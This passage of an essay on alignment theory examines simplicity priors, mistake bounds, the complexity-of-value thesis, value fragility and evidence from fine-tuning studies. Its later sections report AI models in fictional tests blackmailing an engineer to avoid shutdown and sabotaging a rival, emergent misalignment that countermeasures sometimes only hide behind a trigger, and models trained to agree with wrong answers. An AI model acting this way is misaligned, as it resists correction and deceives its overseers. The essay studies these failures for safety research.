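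Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1, on images in ten classes. Guess and check would be impractical, since random labels for even 30 images are all correct only once in 10^30 attempts. So they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through parameter settings that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has often visited. They used the amount of steering needed to estimate how many settings have each combination. As the training set grew from 30 to 300 and then 600 images, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank.

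That advantage means that gradient descent makes fewer mistakes on these images, but also that it departs from the prior, so the guarantee for posterior sampling doesn't carry over to every target. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap between gradient descent and guess and check can be large in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network that reconstructs a matrix from incomplete measurements. As the model gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data, while gradient descent still generalises well. As the model gets deeper, guess and check improves until it is perfect, at least in the linear version.

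Most of these experiments train from scratch, whereas developers usually correct a model by starting from its current parameters. *Neural Redshift* reports that a ReLU network that started at a complex function still ended at a simple one after training on simple data. This suggests that an architecture's bias toward simple functions can outweigh the starting point, though the networks were small and the training data described the whole task rather than a few corrections.

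### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

The truth-table experiments count only functions that fit every training label. Large models rarely fit their data perfectly, so simplicity has to be weighed against accuracy. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory quantifies this trade-off for Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks.

Parameters are continuous, so a single setting has no prior weight of its own. We can instead measure the prior weight of all the settings near a solution that have an average loss within ε of the solution's. (The loss on an example is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label.) For small ε, each halving of ε multiplies this weight by about 2^-λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, therefore interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify parameters with half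 the remaining error.

After n examples, a setting with excess loss ε has become less likely than the solution by a factor of about e^(nε), so only settings with ε up to about 1/n still matter. Their combined prior weight is about n^-λ. The usual log(1/w) is therefore λ log n, and the total score for a solution with average loss L is approximately

nL + λ ln n.

This resembles the MDL score, which adds a term for the data to a term for the description. The posterior concentrates on the solution with the lowest total.

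Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use this formula to compare a simple solution, with loss L1 and coefficient λ1, and a more accurate but more complex one, with L2 < L1 and λ2 > λ1. The simple solution has the lower score when

nL1 + λ1 ln n < nL2 + λ2 ln n.

Moving the losses to one side gives n(L1 − L2) < (λ2 − λ1) ln n, or

n / ln n < (λ2 − λ1) / (L1 − L2).

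The simple solution is therefore preferred while n/ln n is less than the complexity gap divided by the loss gap. With a complexity gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.01, that ratio is 5,000, and the preference switches at about 54,500 examples. If we ignore the smaller terms in the theory, the odds change abruptly, from about 6 × 10^17 to 1 for the simple solution at 50,000 examples to more than 10^21 to 1 against it at 60,000. If the loss gap is zero, as with a rival that fits the feedback perfectly, more of the same data never reverses the preference.

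Rare failures make the loss gap small. Suppose the two solutions differ on only one example in 10,000, and the simple one's loss there is higher by 5. The loss gap is then 0.0005, and the switch comes at about 1.4 million examples, including about 142 failures. If developers collect enough of these failures to make up one example in 100, and the complexity gap stays at 50, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples, including 91 failures. A single failure would be enough if the simple solution had given the correct label a probability of zero, but here that probability was up to 0.7%.

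The coefficient λ differs from program length in several ways. A program's length is fixed, but the complexity term λ log2 n grows with the data, because more examples require more precise parameters. In the case with 54,500 examples, the complexity gap of 50 amounts to 787 bits, and it grows by 50 bits each time the data double. Different parameters that compute the same function can also have different coefficients. And λ depends on the distribution of examples, so adding corrections can change the complexity gap as well as the loss gap. Wang and Murfet used this dependence to shift which of two equally accurate algorithms a network learned, by changing the mix of training data.

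All of this is proved for Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet call its extension to gradient descent a hypothesis, which has some experimental support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and others on transformers, the type of network behind language models. During training, these networks first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to a more complex one. In that case, the simpler solution generalised, while the later one memorised the training tasks.

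### Cheese in the corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, which is how far the average reward falls short of the best achievable average, and n is the number of episodes instead of the number of labelled examples.

They tested the prediction that regret should fall in steps as complexity rises. A network controlled a mouse in an 11 × 11 grid and earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with a larger reward for getting there sooner. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. (The caption to the run they plot puts the corner share at about a third.) The mouse's behaviour typically went through three stages:

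1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner by a shortest path, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

Regret stayed roughly level within each stage and dropped sharply from one stage to the next, while the estimated λ rose. Over 25 networks, λ averaged 28.4 in the first stage, 126.2 in the second and 328.7 in the third. Late in the third stage, λ drifted down although the behaviour hardly changed, so training was moving towards simpler parameters for much the same policy.

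In the second stage, the mouse only moves up and left. Given enough time, it reaches the cheese in all the corner episodes and about 29% of the others, or 57.5% overall. The networks stayed at this stage for a long time despite failing in the remaining 42.5%. Elliott and colleagues point out that if training had stopped there, the mouse would have sought the corner when its designers wanted it to seek cheese.

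The second stage didn't always appear. With a weaker penalty for delay and the cheese in the corner in 30% or 40% of episodes, the networks went directly from the first stage to the third. When the cheese was always in the corner, seeking the cheese and seeking the corner led to the same behaviour in training, and the networks learned to seek the corner.

The order of the stages matches the theory, but the experiment doesn't test the predicted switching point, because nobody has worked out how steps of gradient descent correspond to n. Simplicity may also not be the only reason the second policy lasted. The training rule multiplied each update by the reward that followed, so an episode in which the mouse never found the cheese contributed nothing. A mouse that always moved up or left rarely discovered that another direction would have worked. In the mistake-bound setting, the learner would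 have been shown the correct move after each of those failures.

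## How long a description the intended behaviour needs

Even if training favours functions with short descriptions, that bias helps developers only if the behaviour they want has a short description. The best-known argument that it doesn't is the complexity-of-value thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

In the Arbital encyclopedia article *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that has to do the right things "without further looking at humans", so no later human advice can fill gaps in its design. His thesis is that such an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. In short, he says there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences".

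The thesis doesn't rule out meta solutions, which add a level of indirection, such as an AI that asks people about ambiguous cases or tries to work out what they want. It also leaves aside short descriptions that nobody could use. Yudkowsky allows that a very simple machine might pick out human values by re-running evolution until it produced a species like ours, but he considers this neither feasible nor acceptable. The relevant length is therefore that of the shortest usable program, which may be far greater than K.

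The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and his list is part of the case for the thesis. These values don't seem to reduce to one another. For example, freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful AI that maximised only happiness could eliminate freedom and fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

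Yudkowsky also argues that we should expect attempts to compress human values into a simple principle to fail, because most strings don't compress. At most one 1,000-byte string in 2^80 has a 990-byte description. But that proportion applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, whose products often contain patterns. The counting argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a simple principle, but it can't show that none exists.

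### What the thesis implies for corrections

If the shortest usable description of the target has L bits, a weighted vote over usable programs makes at most L mistakes. Yudkowsky's running example is a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, which would limit the vote to 8,000 mistakes, though the thesis itself doesn't specify a number.

A long description raises this limit, but the learner may still make few mistakes, as the rule with one random 1,000-digit exception showed. Nobody has established whether the possible standards of conduct are more like that rule or like a shattered class, where most targets with long descriptions do take many mistakes to learn.

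The thesis is also about an AI that receives no more data from humans. Every correction is such data, so the thesis could be entirely true even if correction worked well. It implies that a lot of information has to come from corrections or from data the system has already learned from.

Yudkowsky worries that labelled examples may not settle every part of a complex description. Suppose they leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes open, so that the target holds 2^-400 of the surviving weight. The learner could then go years without a mistake, but the bound would still allow up to 400 more once it meets cases that depend on those bytes.

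### The genome as an upper limit

One simple argument that human values can't be arbitrarily complex is based on the size of the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four chemicals and so takes 2 bits to record, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky (1997), in *raw genome length not a good measure of organism complexity*, remarked that this was less than the capacity of an ordinary hard drive, and treated it as an upper limit on the data needed to build a person.

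To turn this into a limit on the complexity of values, we can imagine a program that contains the genome and a simulator of chemistry. With enough computing power, it could grow simulated people, study them and work out what they value. The length of this program is an upper bound on K. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* adds some facts about the climate and the genomes of enough crops to feed the simulated people. It puts the total at roughly 10 gigabytes, but suggests that this may be ten or a hundred times too high.

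According to Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, the best general compression removes only about 25% of the genome, which would leave about 560 megabytes. (Some methods remove over 99%, but they store only the differences from a reference genome, which someone has to supply.) Dynomight also guesses that between 75% and 98% of a person's DNA could be removed without changing how that person looks or behaves. That would leave 30 to 375 megabytes of the 12 billion bits in both copies of the genome. The essay's own figures are twice as high because its last step counts the 2 bits per base twice.

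These limits on mistakes are too large to be very reassuring. Six billion corrections at one per second would take 190 years, and a 30-megabyte description still allows 240 million mistakes.

One objection is that a genome can't produce a person by itself. *oversimplification when generalizing from dna* points to the machinery of the cell, the fertilised egg and the womb. The program can include these, though they make the description longer. A commenter in the discussion *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares the genome to the seed from which a video game generates a whole world, and argues that the brain could therefore be more complex than the genome. The reply there is that generating a world from a seed doesn't create useful design by itself. To get a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify, someone would have to search about 2^100 seeds, and the seed that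 worked would take about 100 bits to write down.

A more serious objection is that people learn many of their values. The same genome could produce a medieval monk or a modern atheist, so describing the values of either seems to require a record of their upbringing as well as the genome. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* therefore applies its genome limit only to values that don't depend on history and social context.

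With unlimited computing, though, the description doesn't have to include the experience. If the laws of physics have a short description, a program could simulate them and regenerate the monk along with his century of experience. The program would need extra bits only to specify which simulated history is ours. If the simulation produced a hundred billion intelligent species, picking out one of them would take 37 bits. The real number could be far higher, because every chance event that changed the course of history may add to it. Still, the total might be much smaller than a full record of human experience, and perhaps even smaller than the genome.

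This seems to be of little use to a learner. A computable learner that limits the running time of each program would have to exclude the simulation, so its mistake bound depends on the longer description, which includes the results of evolution and experience.

### Three things the target could be

The estimates vary partly because "the intended behaviour" can mean at least three things.

The most demanding target is a full account of human values, which would settle every case, even those nobody has met. The genome argument is about this target. Without a vast simulation to work out its contents, the account would have to state them directly. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives a high estimate of what an AI would need to know about people before we could trust it with a task like curing cancer: a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and sociology.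 With illustrations, that could reach a terabyte. A full account of human values could be longer still.

A pointer refers to human values without listing them, for example as "what these people would endorse". The phrase is short, but a program would also have to define who these people are, what counts as endorsing something, and under what conditions they would be asked. If the program can consult the people, or if each instance comes with enough evidence about them, its description needs only the rule for using that evidence; otherwise it must also contain the evidence. Nobody has written a rule that works, so we can't estimate the rule's length by measuring an example. Arbital lists finding a simple rule for inferring people's true values from observations of them as an unsolved problem.

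The least demanding target is a modest standard of conduct, such as following instructions honestly and avoiding serious harm. One way to estimate the length of its description is to look at how much people read before others trust them with similar responsibilities. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggests that about twenty 1,000-page books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, or about 100 megabytes, would be enough for looking after one species, and gives a similar figure for raising children. These readers already understand language and the physical world, and the post likewise assumes that the AI has a language model to draw on. The post doesn't count the model's size, so its figure is a conditional description length.

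| Basis of the estimate | Size | Limit on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 750 MB | 6 billion |
| Genome after 25% compression | 560 MB | 4.5 billion |
| Only the DNA that matters (a guess) | 30–375 MB | 240 million–3 billion |
| Books on zookeeping or parenting | 100 MB | 800 million |
| 10,000 illustrated reference books | 1 TB | 8 trillion |

The books are probably a poor guide to the length of a modest standard. They contain mostly facts, such as doses and diets, and a code of conduct for an assistant might fit in far fewer pages. But it would rely on words like "instruction", "honest" and "harm", which are easy to use and very hard to define in a program.

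In the discussion attached to Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questions whether the degree of complexity matters for policy. He argues that even if everyone were sure they wanted only diamonds, we wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete definition of that goal. Yudkowsky replies that it matters where the complexity lies. If only humanity's long-term future is complicated, an AI restricted to modest tasks avoids most of the problem. Restricting the AI doesn't help if it is also hard to specify "paint all the cars pink" without getting galaxies full of pink cars, or to make an AI pause safely when someone presses a button.

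### Is 99% right good enough?

A simple approximation of a very long target rule can greatly lower the mistake bound. If the exact rule takes 8 million bits, but a 10,000-bit rule is right on 99% of a million trials, the weighted majority algorithm with β = 1/2 makes at most about 48,000 mistakes. The exact rule alone would give a bound of 19 million, more than the number of trials.

This counts all mistakes equally, and the dispute is about whether the remaining ones could be disastrous. In the essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes a mind that has almost all human values except boredom and spends eternity replaying one highly optimised experience. Another mind values everything except subjective experience, and fills the universe with discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky thinks that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be. In Arbital's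 version, an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggests that the missing part would not often be essential. In medicine or parenting, a few basics prevent most disasters, and most of the knowledge concerns details and unusual cases. A doctor who believes that strychnine cures colds is dangerous however much else they know, but most errors are much less harmful. The post makes an exception for systems close to their engineering limits and for contests with an intelligent opponent.

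I think the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of approximation. Suppose an AI's valuation g is within ε of the human valuation f for every possible outcome. Let x be the outcome that g ranks highest and y the one that f ranks highest. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε,

so choosing by g loses at most 2ε. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that values are reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that they are fragile in their initial definition. But a valuation that is right for 99% of outcomes may be wrong by any amount on the others, and an AI that searches for the highest-scoring outcome may pick one of those.

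Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues formalise this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). In their model, training guarantees that g resembles f in some specified way, and the AI then optimises the world for g with ever greater power. They call g catastrophic if this optimisation always drives expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting point and method.

In their simplest version, the world has finitely many states and training limits the share on which g and f differ. If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong state is enough for a catastrophe. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, where people give the four settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so an AI could be right about more than 99.9999%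 of them and still choose the crash. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic g usually has to be wrong about all of them and one other state.

The result is worse for continuous worlds. Even if training makes large disagreements between f and g arbitrarily rare, a catastrophic g still exists as long as those disagreements remain possible. Roughly, this g matches f almost everywhere but differs sharply from it in a tiny region around the worst state.

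These theorems show that catastrophic valuations can pass the test, which is much weaker than showing that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their spike isn't natural, and that they expect most natural valuations that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need a prior over valuations. They suggest one that favours simplicity, but note that its verdict depends on the choice of universal machine. (The obvious description of the railway AI's valuation is the human one plus an exception, which is longer than the human one alone.)

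The model also assumes unlimited optimisation. An AI that picked at random from the top 1% of the 20-switch settings would choose the crash only about once in 10,000 picks. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs, called quantilizers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), found conditions under which optimising any objective that omits some of the things people care about eventually leaves people arbitrarily badly off. Neth pointed out, however, that an objective could include everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values. Cross and colleagues therefore study an AI that cares about all the right things but trades them off differently. Such an AI always reaches an outcome where none of these things can improve without another getting worse. How badly this can turn out depends on how bad the worst such outcome is by human standards.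 For example, a restaurant AI that values both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable AI that cares only about outcomes. They show that, under their assumptions, a safe objective for this AI must contain at least d/p bits of information about what people want. p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the AI could bring about any particular outcome, and d measures how far the required performance is above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If safety requires an average value of 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.001, and p is one in a million, then d is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits.

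The theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the others. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, since values with no pattern have no short description. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes are grouped and share a value, but the groups' values are still independent of each other. If a short rule connects those values, the minimum no longer applies.

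They also find that a less capable AI can do well with much less information. For any positive number of bits, under a mild condition, pursuing some objective with some limited degree of optimisation does better than acting without any information.

In all these catastrophe results, the objective stays fixed while the AI optimises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the objective over time, even though each version is incomplete.

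## How pretraining shortens the description

By the time a developer starts correcting a language model, the model has already gone through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It has learned to predict trillions of words, many of them about what people want, resent and forgive. Even if human values have no short description on their own, as the complexity-of-value thesis holds, they may have a short one for a program that can consult the model. The relevant measure is then the conditional description length, the number of bits needed to specify the intended behaviour once the model is given.

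### A bound on the errors still to come

Solomonoff's theorem limits the mixture's error from the first symbol onwards. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber start counting later, after the mixture has seen data x of length l. Let μ be the true process and K(μ|x) the length of the shortest program that outputs μ when it receives x as input. They prove that the expected relative entropy between μ and the mixture, added up over all later steps and expressed in bits, is at most

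K(μ|x) + K(l),

plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. If μ is deterministic, this also limits the number of mistakes, since each one adds at least one bit to the sum.

The proof uses a second predictor that copies the mixture for the first l symbols, then restarts with weight 2^-K(ν|x) on each hypothesis ν.

1. After the restart, this predictor gives any continuation y at least 2^-K(μ|x) times its true probability, because μ is one of the hypotheses.
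2. A program needs only the number l to construct this predictor, so the predictor belongs to the mixture's own class, with a weight of about 2^-K(l).
3. Having seen x, the mixture therefore gives y at least about 2^-(K(μ|x) + K(l)) times its true probability. The size of that exponent is the bound.

The improvement can be large. Suppose each symbol is a whole 512 × 512 image in 24-bit colour, and the same patternless image appears repeatedly. Describing the image takes about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's theorem allows about that many mistakes. Once the mixture has seen the image, the rest of the description is just "repeat it", and the number of further mistakes is at most a constant that doesn't depend on the image's size.

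For a language model, x would be the pretraining text and the later symbols would include an overseer's labels. Chernov and colleagues note that the program only has to specify how the sequence continues, so it can ignore whatever produced the text. The K(l) term is also small, at most about 2 log2 l plus a constant, or roughly 80 bits for a trillion words.

Earlier data help even more where the original bound is exponential. If data cut a target's description from 40 bits to 10, and the learner weights hypotheses by the new lengths, the limit for a weighted vote falls by 30 mistakes. The limit for a learner that commits to the simplest consistent hypothesis falls from about a trillion to 1,023. (Any extra term goes into the exponent too, so in such cases a K(l) of 80 bits would be ruinous.)

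### Why the bound needs a second term

K(μ|x) is not enough by itself. Suppose the sequence is l zeros followed by ones forever, and x is the l zeros. A program given x can count the zeros to find where the switch comes, so K(μ|x) is tiny. But the mixture gives a switch at that point a probability of only about 2^-K(l), as it did after a long run of 1s, so that single step adds about K(l) bits.

The program was able to cheat because the length of the data happened to reveal the answer. Chernov and colleagues close this loophole with a stricter conditional complexity, in which the program must output the same process from x and from every longer sequence that begins with x. The stopping point then gives nothing away. In the resulting bound, K(l) disappears and K(d) takes its place, where

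d = log2(ξ(x)/μ(x)),

rounded up, and ξ is the mixture. This number, the randomness deficiency, measures how untypical the data are of the process that produced them.

A fair coin that lands heads 1,000 times in a row shows why typicality matters. The true probability of that run is 2^-1000, while the mixture gives it a far higher probability because "always heads" is a short rule, so d is close to 1,000. The mixture now gives another head a probability near 1, so its prediction will be badly wrong at the first tail, even though "fair coin" has a very short description. Such cases have little effect on Solomonoff's theorem, which averages over all possible pasts, because they are so rare that the chance of d exceeding even 20 is less than one in a million.

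The bound on recovery is still small, though, because it includes the number of bits needed to write d down, not d itself. For a d of 1,000, that number is at most about 20 bits plus a constant. Roughly, the mixture can switch to a hypothesis such as "1,000 heads, then a fair coin". An assistant would be in a similar position if its first thousand approved answers all happened to be long, even though the overseer didn't care about length.

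These results hold for the universal mixture, which contains the restarting predictor. For an ordinary class of hypotheses, the bound on future error is the logarithm of one over the target's current share of the surviving weight. Chernov and colleagues point out that this share needn't match K(μ|x), even approximately, and even when the prior weights are 2^-K. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for other classes. So even if the target has a short description given the pretraining data, that doesn't by itself guarantee that a trained network will make few further errors.

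### Measuring the bits that remain

The length of these descriptions is partly an empirical question. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for three ordinary language tasks. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which of them to use. Critics and supporters had been arguing about different things because nobody had defined "superficial".

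Their definition starts with a task T, which consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a rule for scoring each answer. A program's score is its average over that distribution. The complexity of the task at performance δ, given a model with parameters θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : the score of P, with access to θ, is at least δ }.

This is close to a conditional Kolmogorov complexity, except that the program may be wrong some of the time. Like K, it is uncomputable, so the researchers look for short programs that work and report their lengths. They count the bits in a Python script and any data it loads, while treating standard software libraries as part of the machine. They build the programs in three ways:

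- **Examples.** The program contains a few training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The model itself compresses the examples, so text that it already predicts well takes few bits.
- **Parameters.** The program contains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and inserts them into the model.
- **Prompts.** The program leaves the model unchanged and puts a compressed prompt in front of each question.

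The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were grade-school maths problems, translation from English into French, and following instructions whose results software can check, such as "use only lowercase". With no adaptation, the pretrained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems right. The table gives some of the programs that improved them. (BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.)

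| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Maths | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Maths | 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3-7B | Maths | 5 million bits | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B | Instructions | 25 million bits | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 | Maths | 50 billion bits | 58.4%, its best |

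The program in the first row is 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, which is about the length of a short paragraph. Much of it may be boilerplate. The script for a prompt-based program takes 3,704 bits on its own, so if this program is of that kind, only 654 bits relate to maths.

The rest of the table is less encouraging, because the last few points of performance can take thousands or millions of times as many bits as the first large gain. Across the three models, the best instruction-following scores took programs on the order of 10 million bits.

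After post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement for SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that practice data for both the maths and the instruction tasks, which post-training had included, could partly explain this drop in useful program length.

All these lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. The researchers also can't measure how long the programs would be without a model, so they can't calculate how many bits pretraining saves. None of the tasks measures values such as honesty, which an assistant can lack even if it avoids commas on request.

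### From few bits to few corrections

An optimist could extend the argument to values. Today's models can explain why a particular lie would hurt someone, so they already represent much of what people care about. A program that acts on that representation might need only a few thousand bits, which would limit the model to at most a few thousand mistakes.

This argument has some merit, but pretraining can't give every behaviour a short description. Conditional description lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality just as ordinary ones do, so at most 1,024 behaviours can have conditional descriptions of 10 bits or fewer. A model that can describe honest conduct can also describe how a con artist behaves, so the optimist needs a reason to think that the intended behaviour is among those with short descriptions, and that the short program would use the model's knowledge of ethics.

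A small bit count also doesn't establish that fine-tuning will make few mistakes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on the full datasets, which for maths contained 395,000 examples, and counted only the bits in the finished adapter, not the effort of finding it. A mistake bound concerns the errors a learner makes while finding the target. If the learner predicts by a vote over all programs, weighted by length, then the length of the target program limits those errors, but nobody has shown that fine-tuning behaves like such a vote.

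The programs also make mistakes, so they don't fit the realisable case. The 4,358-bit maths program is wrong on 278 problems in every thousand. With β = 1/2, the weighted majority algorithm's bound adds about 2.4 mistakes for each of these, or 670 per thousand problems, on top of the part that depends on description length. A program's average accuracy is also weak evidence of how it will behave in rare situations where a single failure could be serious.

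So we need evidence about what actually happens when developers correct pretrained models.

### Corrections that carry over and corrections that don't

In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, or sabotaged a rival's work. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried the obvious correction of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated transcripts of the assistant behaving well in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests of this kind fell only from 22% to 15%.

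That is a small improvement for 10,000 corrections, nearly all of them close to the test cases. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the transcripts also contained good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data. To produce these transcripts, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, then deleted the instructions before training.

Training on a quite different dataset reached the same level with only 3 million tokens. The dataset consists of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, whereas in the tests the AI faces the dilemma and has to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit. Training on test-like scenarios had reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on the audit, which makes the problem harder to detect.

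The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 itself had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

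This fits the idea that the model already had most of what it needed and that good data pointed to it. The researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They suspect that in unfamiliar settings the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs in dramatic stories. If so, the model could already represent good conduct but applied it mainly when playing the character that safety training had shaped.

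Still, 3 million tokens is over two million words, which is too many to call "a few corrections". Kutasov and colleagues also tested a finite set of scenarios, mainly on mid-sized and small models, and don't fully understand why their methods work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report further evidence that fixes can work beyond the setting they were developed in. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents worked on one failure at a time and could check their progress against public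 benchmarks, so much of the information in the final method came from repeated scoring, which isn't available for a failure that nobody has noticed.

Anthropic's own interpretability team is less optimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of the team's experience, not a controlled experiment, but it came from the same company seven months after the advice experiments, so the better methods evidently hadn't settled whether alignment training generalises well.

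### Narrow lessons in bad behaviour

Training can also generalise too broadly. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in many unrelated situations. A natural explanation is that, given the pretrained model, "behave badly" has a shorter description than "behave badly on this subject and well on all others".

If so, the narrow version should be hard to reach even when it fits the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for it by running one narrow fine-tuning under different learning schedules. They found no strong run that fitted the training data about as well or better and also behaved better elsewhere. This is what the explanation predicts, but varying the schedule explores only some of the possible solutions and doesn't measure how many bits either behaviour takes.

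The starting model also seemed to shape the outcome. Its internal activations on a test question, recorded before the fine-tuning, helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer that question. Even activations from the purely pretrained model helped predict this. The fine-tuning also tended to shift activations in more similar ways on test and training questions whose activations overlapped more.

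Researchers don't agree on the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the breadth of the effect as unexplained and notes that its measured size changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. Known countermeasures reduce the effect but don't remove it. Some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

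These experiments don't fit any simple rule about which behaviours pretraining makes shorter to describe. If general behaviours always had shorter descriptions than narrow ones, Anthropic's 10,000 transcripts of good conduct should have produced good conduct in general. Emergent misalignment, on the other hand, wouldn't happen if narrow behaviours always had the shorter descriptions. The comparison is loose because the models and data differed, but it suggests that conditional description lengths have to be estimated for each behaviour and each model.

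### Can simplicity correct errors in the feedback?

So far, the corrections have been assumed to be right. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious conjecture that a pretrained model would learn the intended behaviour despite mistakes in its feedback, because that behaviour is a simpler explanation of the data than the same behaviour plus the overseer's errors. To support this, they cite work by Burns and others in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors. They expect the conjecture to fail for systematic errors, because a simple bad habit can then explain much of the feedback.

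Their experiments mainly tested a remedy, but the comparison runs, which used ordinary training on flawed feedback, bear on the conjecture. In one, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. An automated grader rated the model as even-handed on 82.0% of paired prompts before training and 49.8% after. A neutral style lay between the two slants, but no training example used it and the model didn't generalize to it.

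The other experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing anyway, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The rate of false agreement was 47.4% before ordinary training and 47.9% after it.

This second result is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it looks. If s was spread evenly over its range, a model that couldn't see s earned 1 on average for agreeing with a wrong answer, the same as for correcting it. Simplicity would then have favoured the wrong behaviour, because "always agree" is a simpler rule than doing the sum.

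As a remedy, each training example included an accurate description of the evaluator, such as its political slant or how easily flattery swayed it. At test time, the model received a description of an ideal evaluator that it had never seen in training. A single rule, "give this evaluator what it would reward", fits all the flawed feedback and covers the intended case. Even-handedness rose to 64.8%, while mismatched descriptions left it at 49.4%. False agreement fell to 21.6% on average, but the result depended heavily on the random seed. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond to the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with wrong answers.

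## Simpler rivals that fit the same feedback

Suppose an overseer has correctly labelled a thousand of an assistant's answers as true or false. The labels fit the hypothesis "say what is true", but they also fit the rival "say what the overseer believes", because the overseer was right every time. More correct labels can't distinguish between the two.

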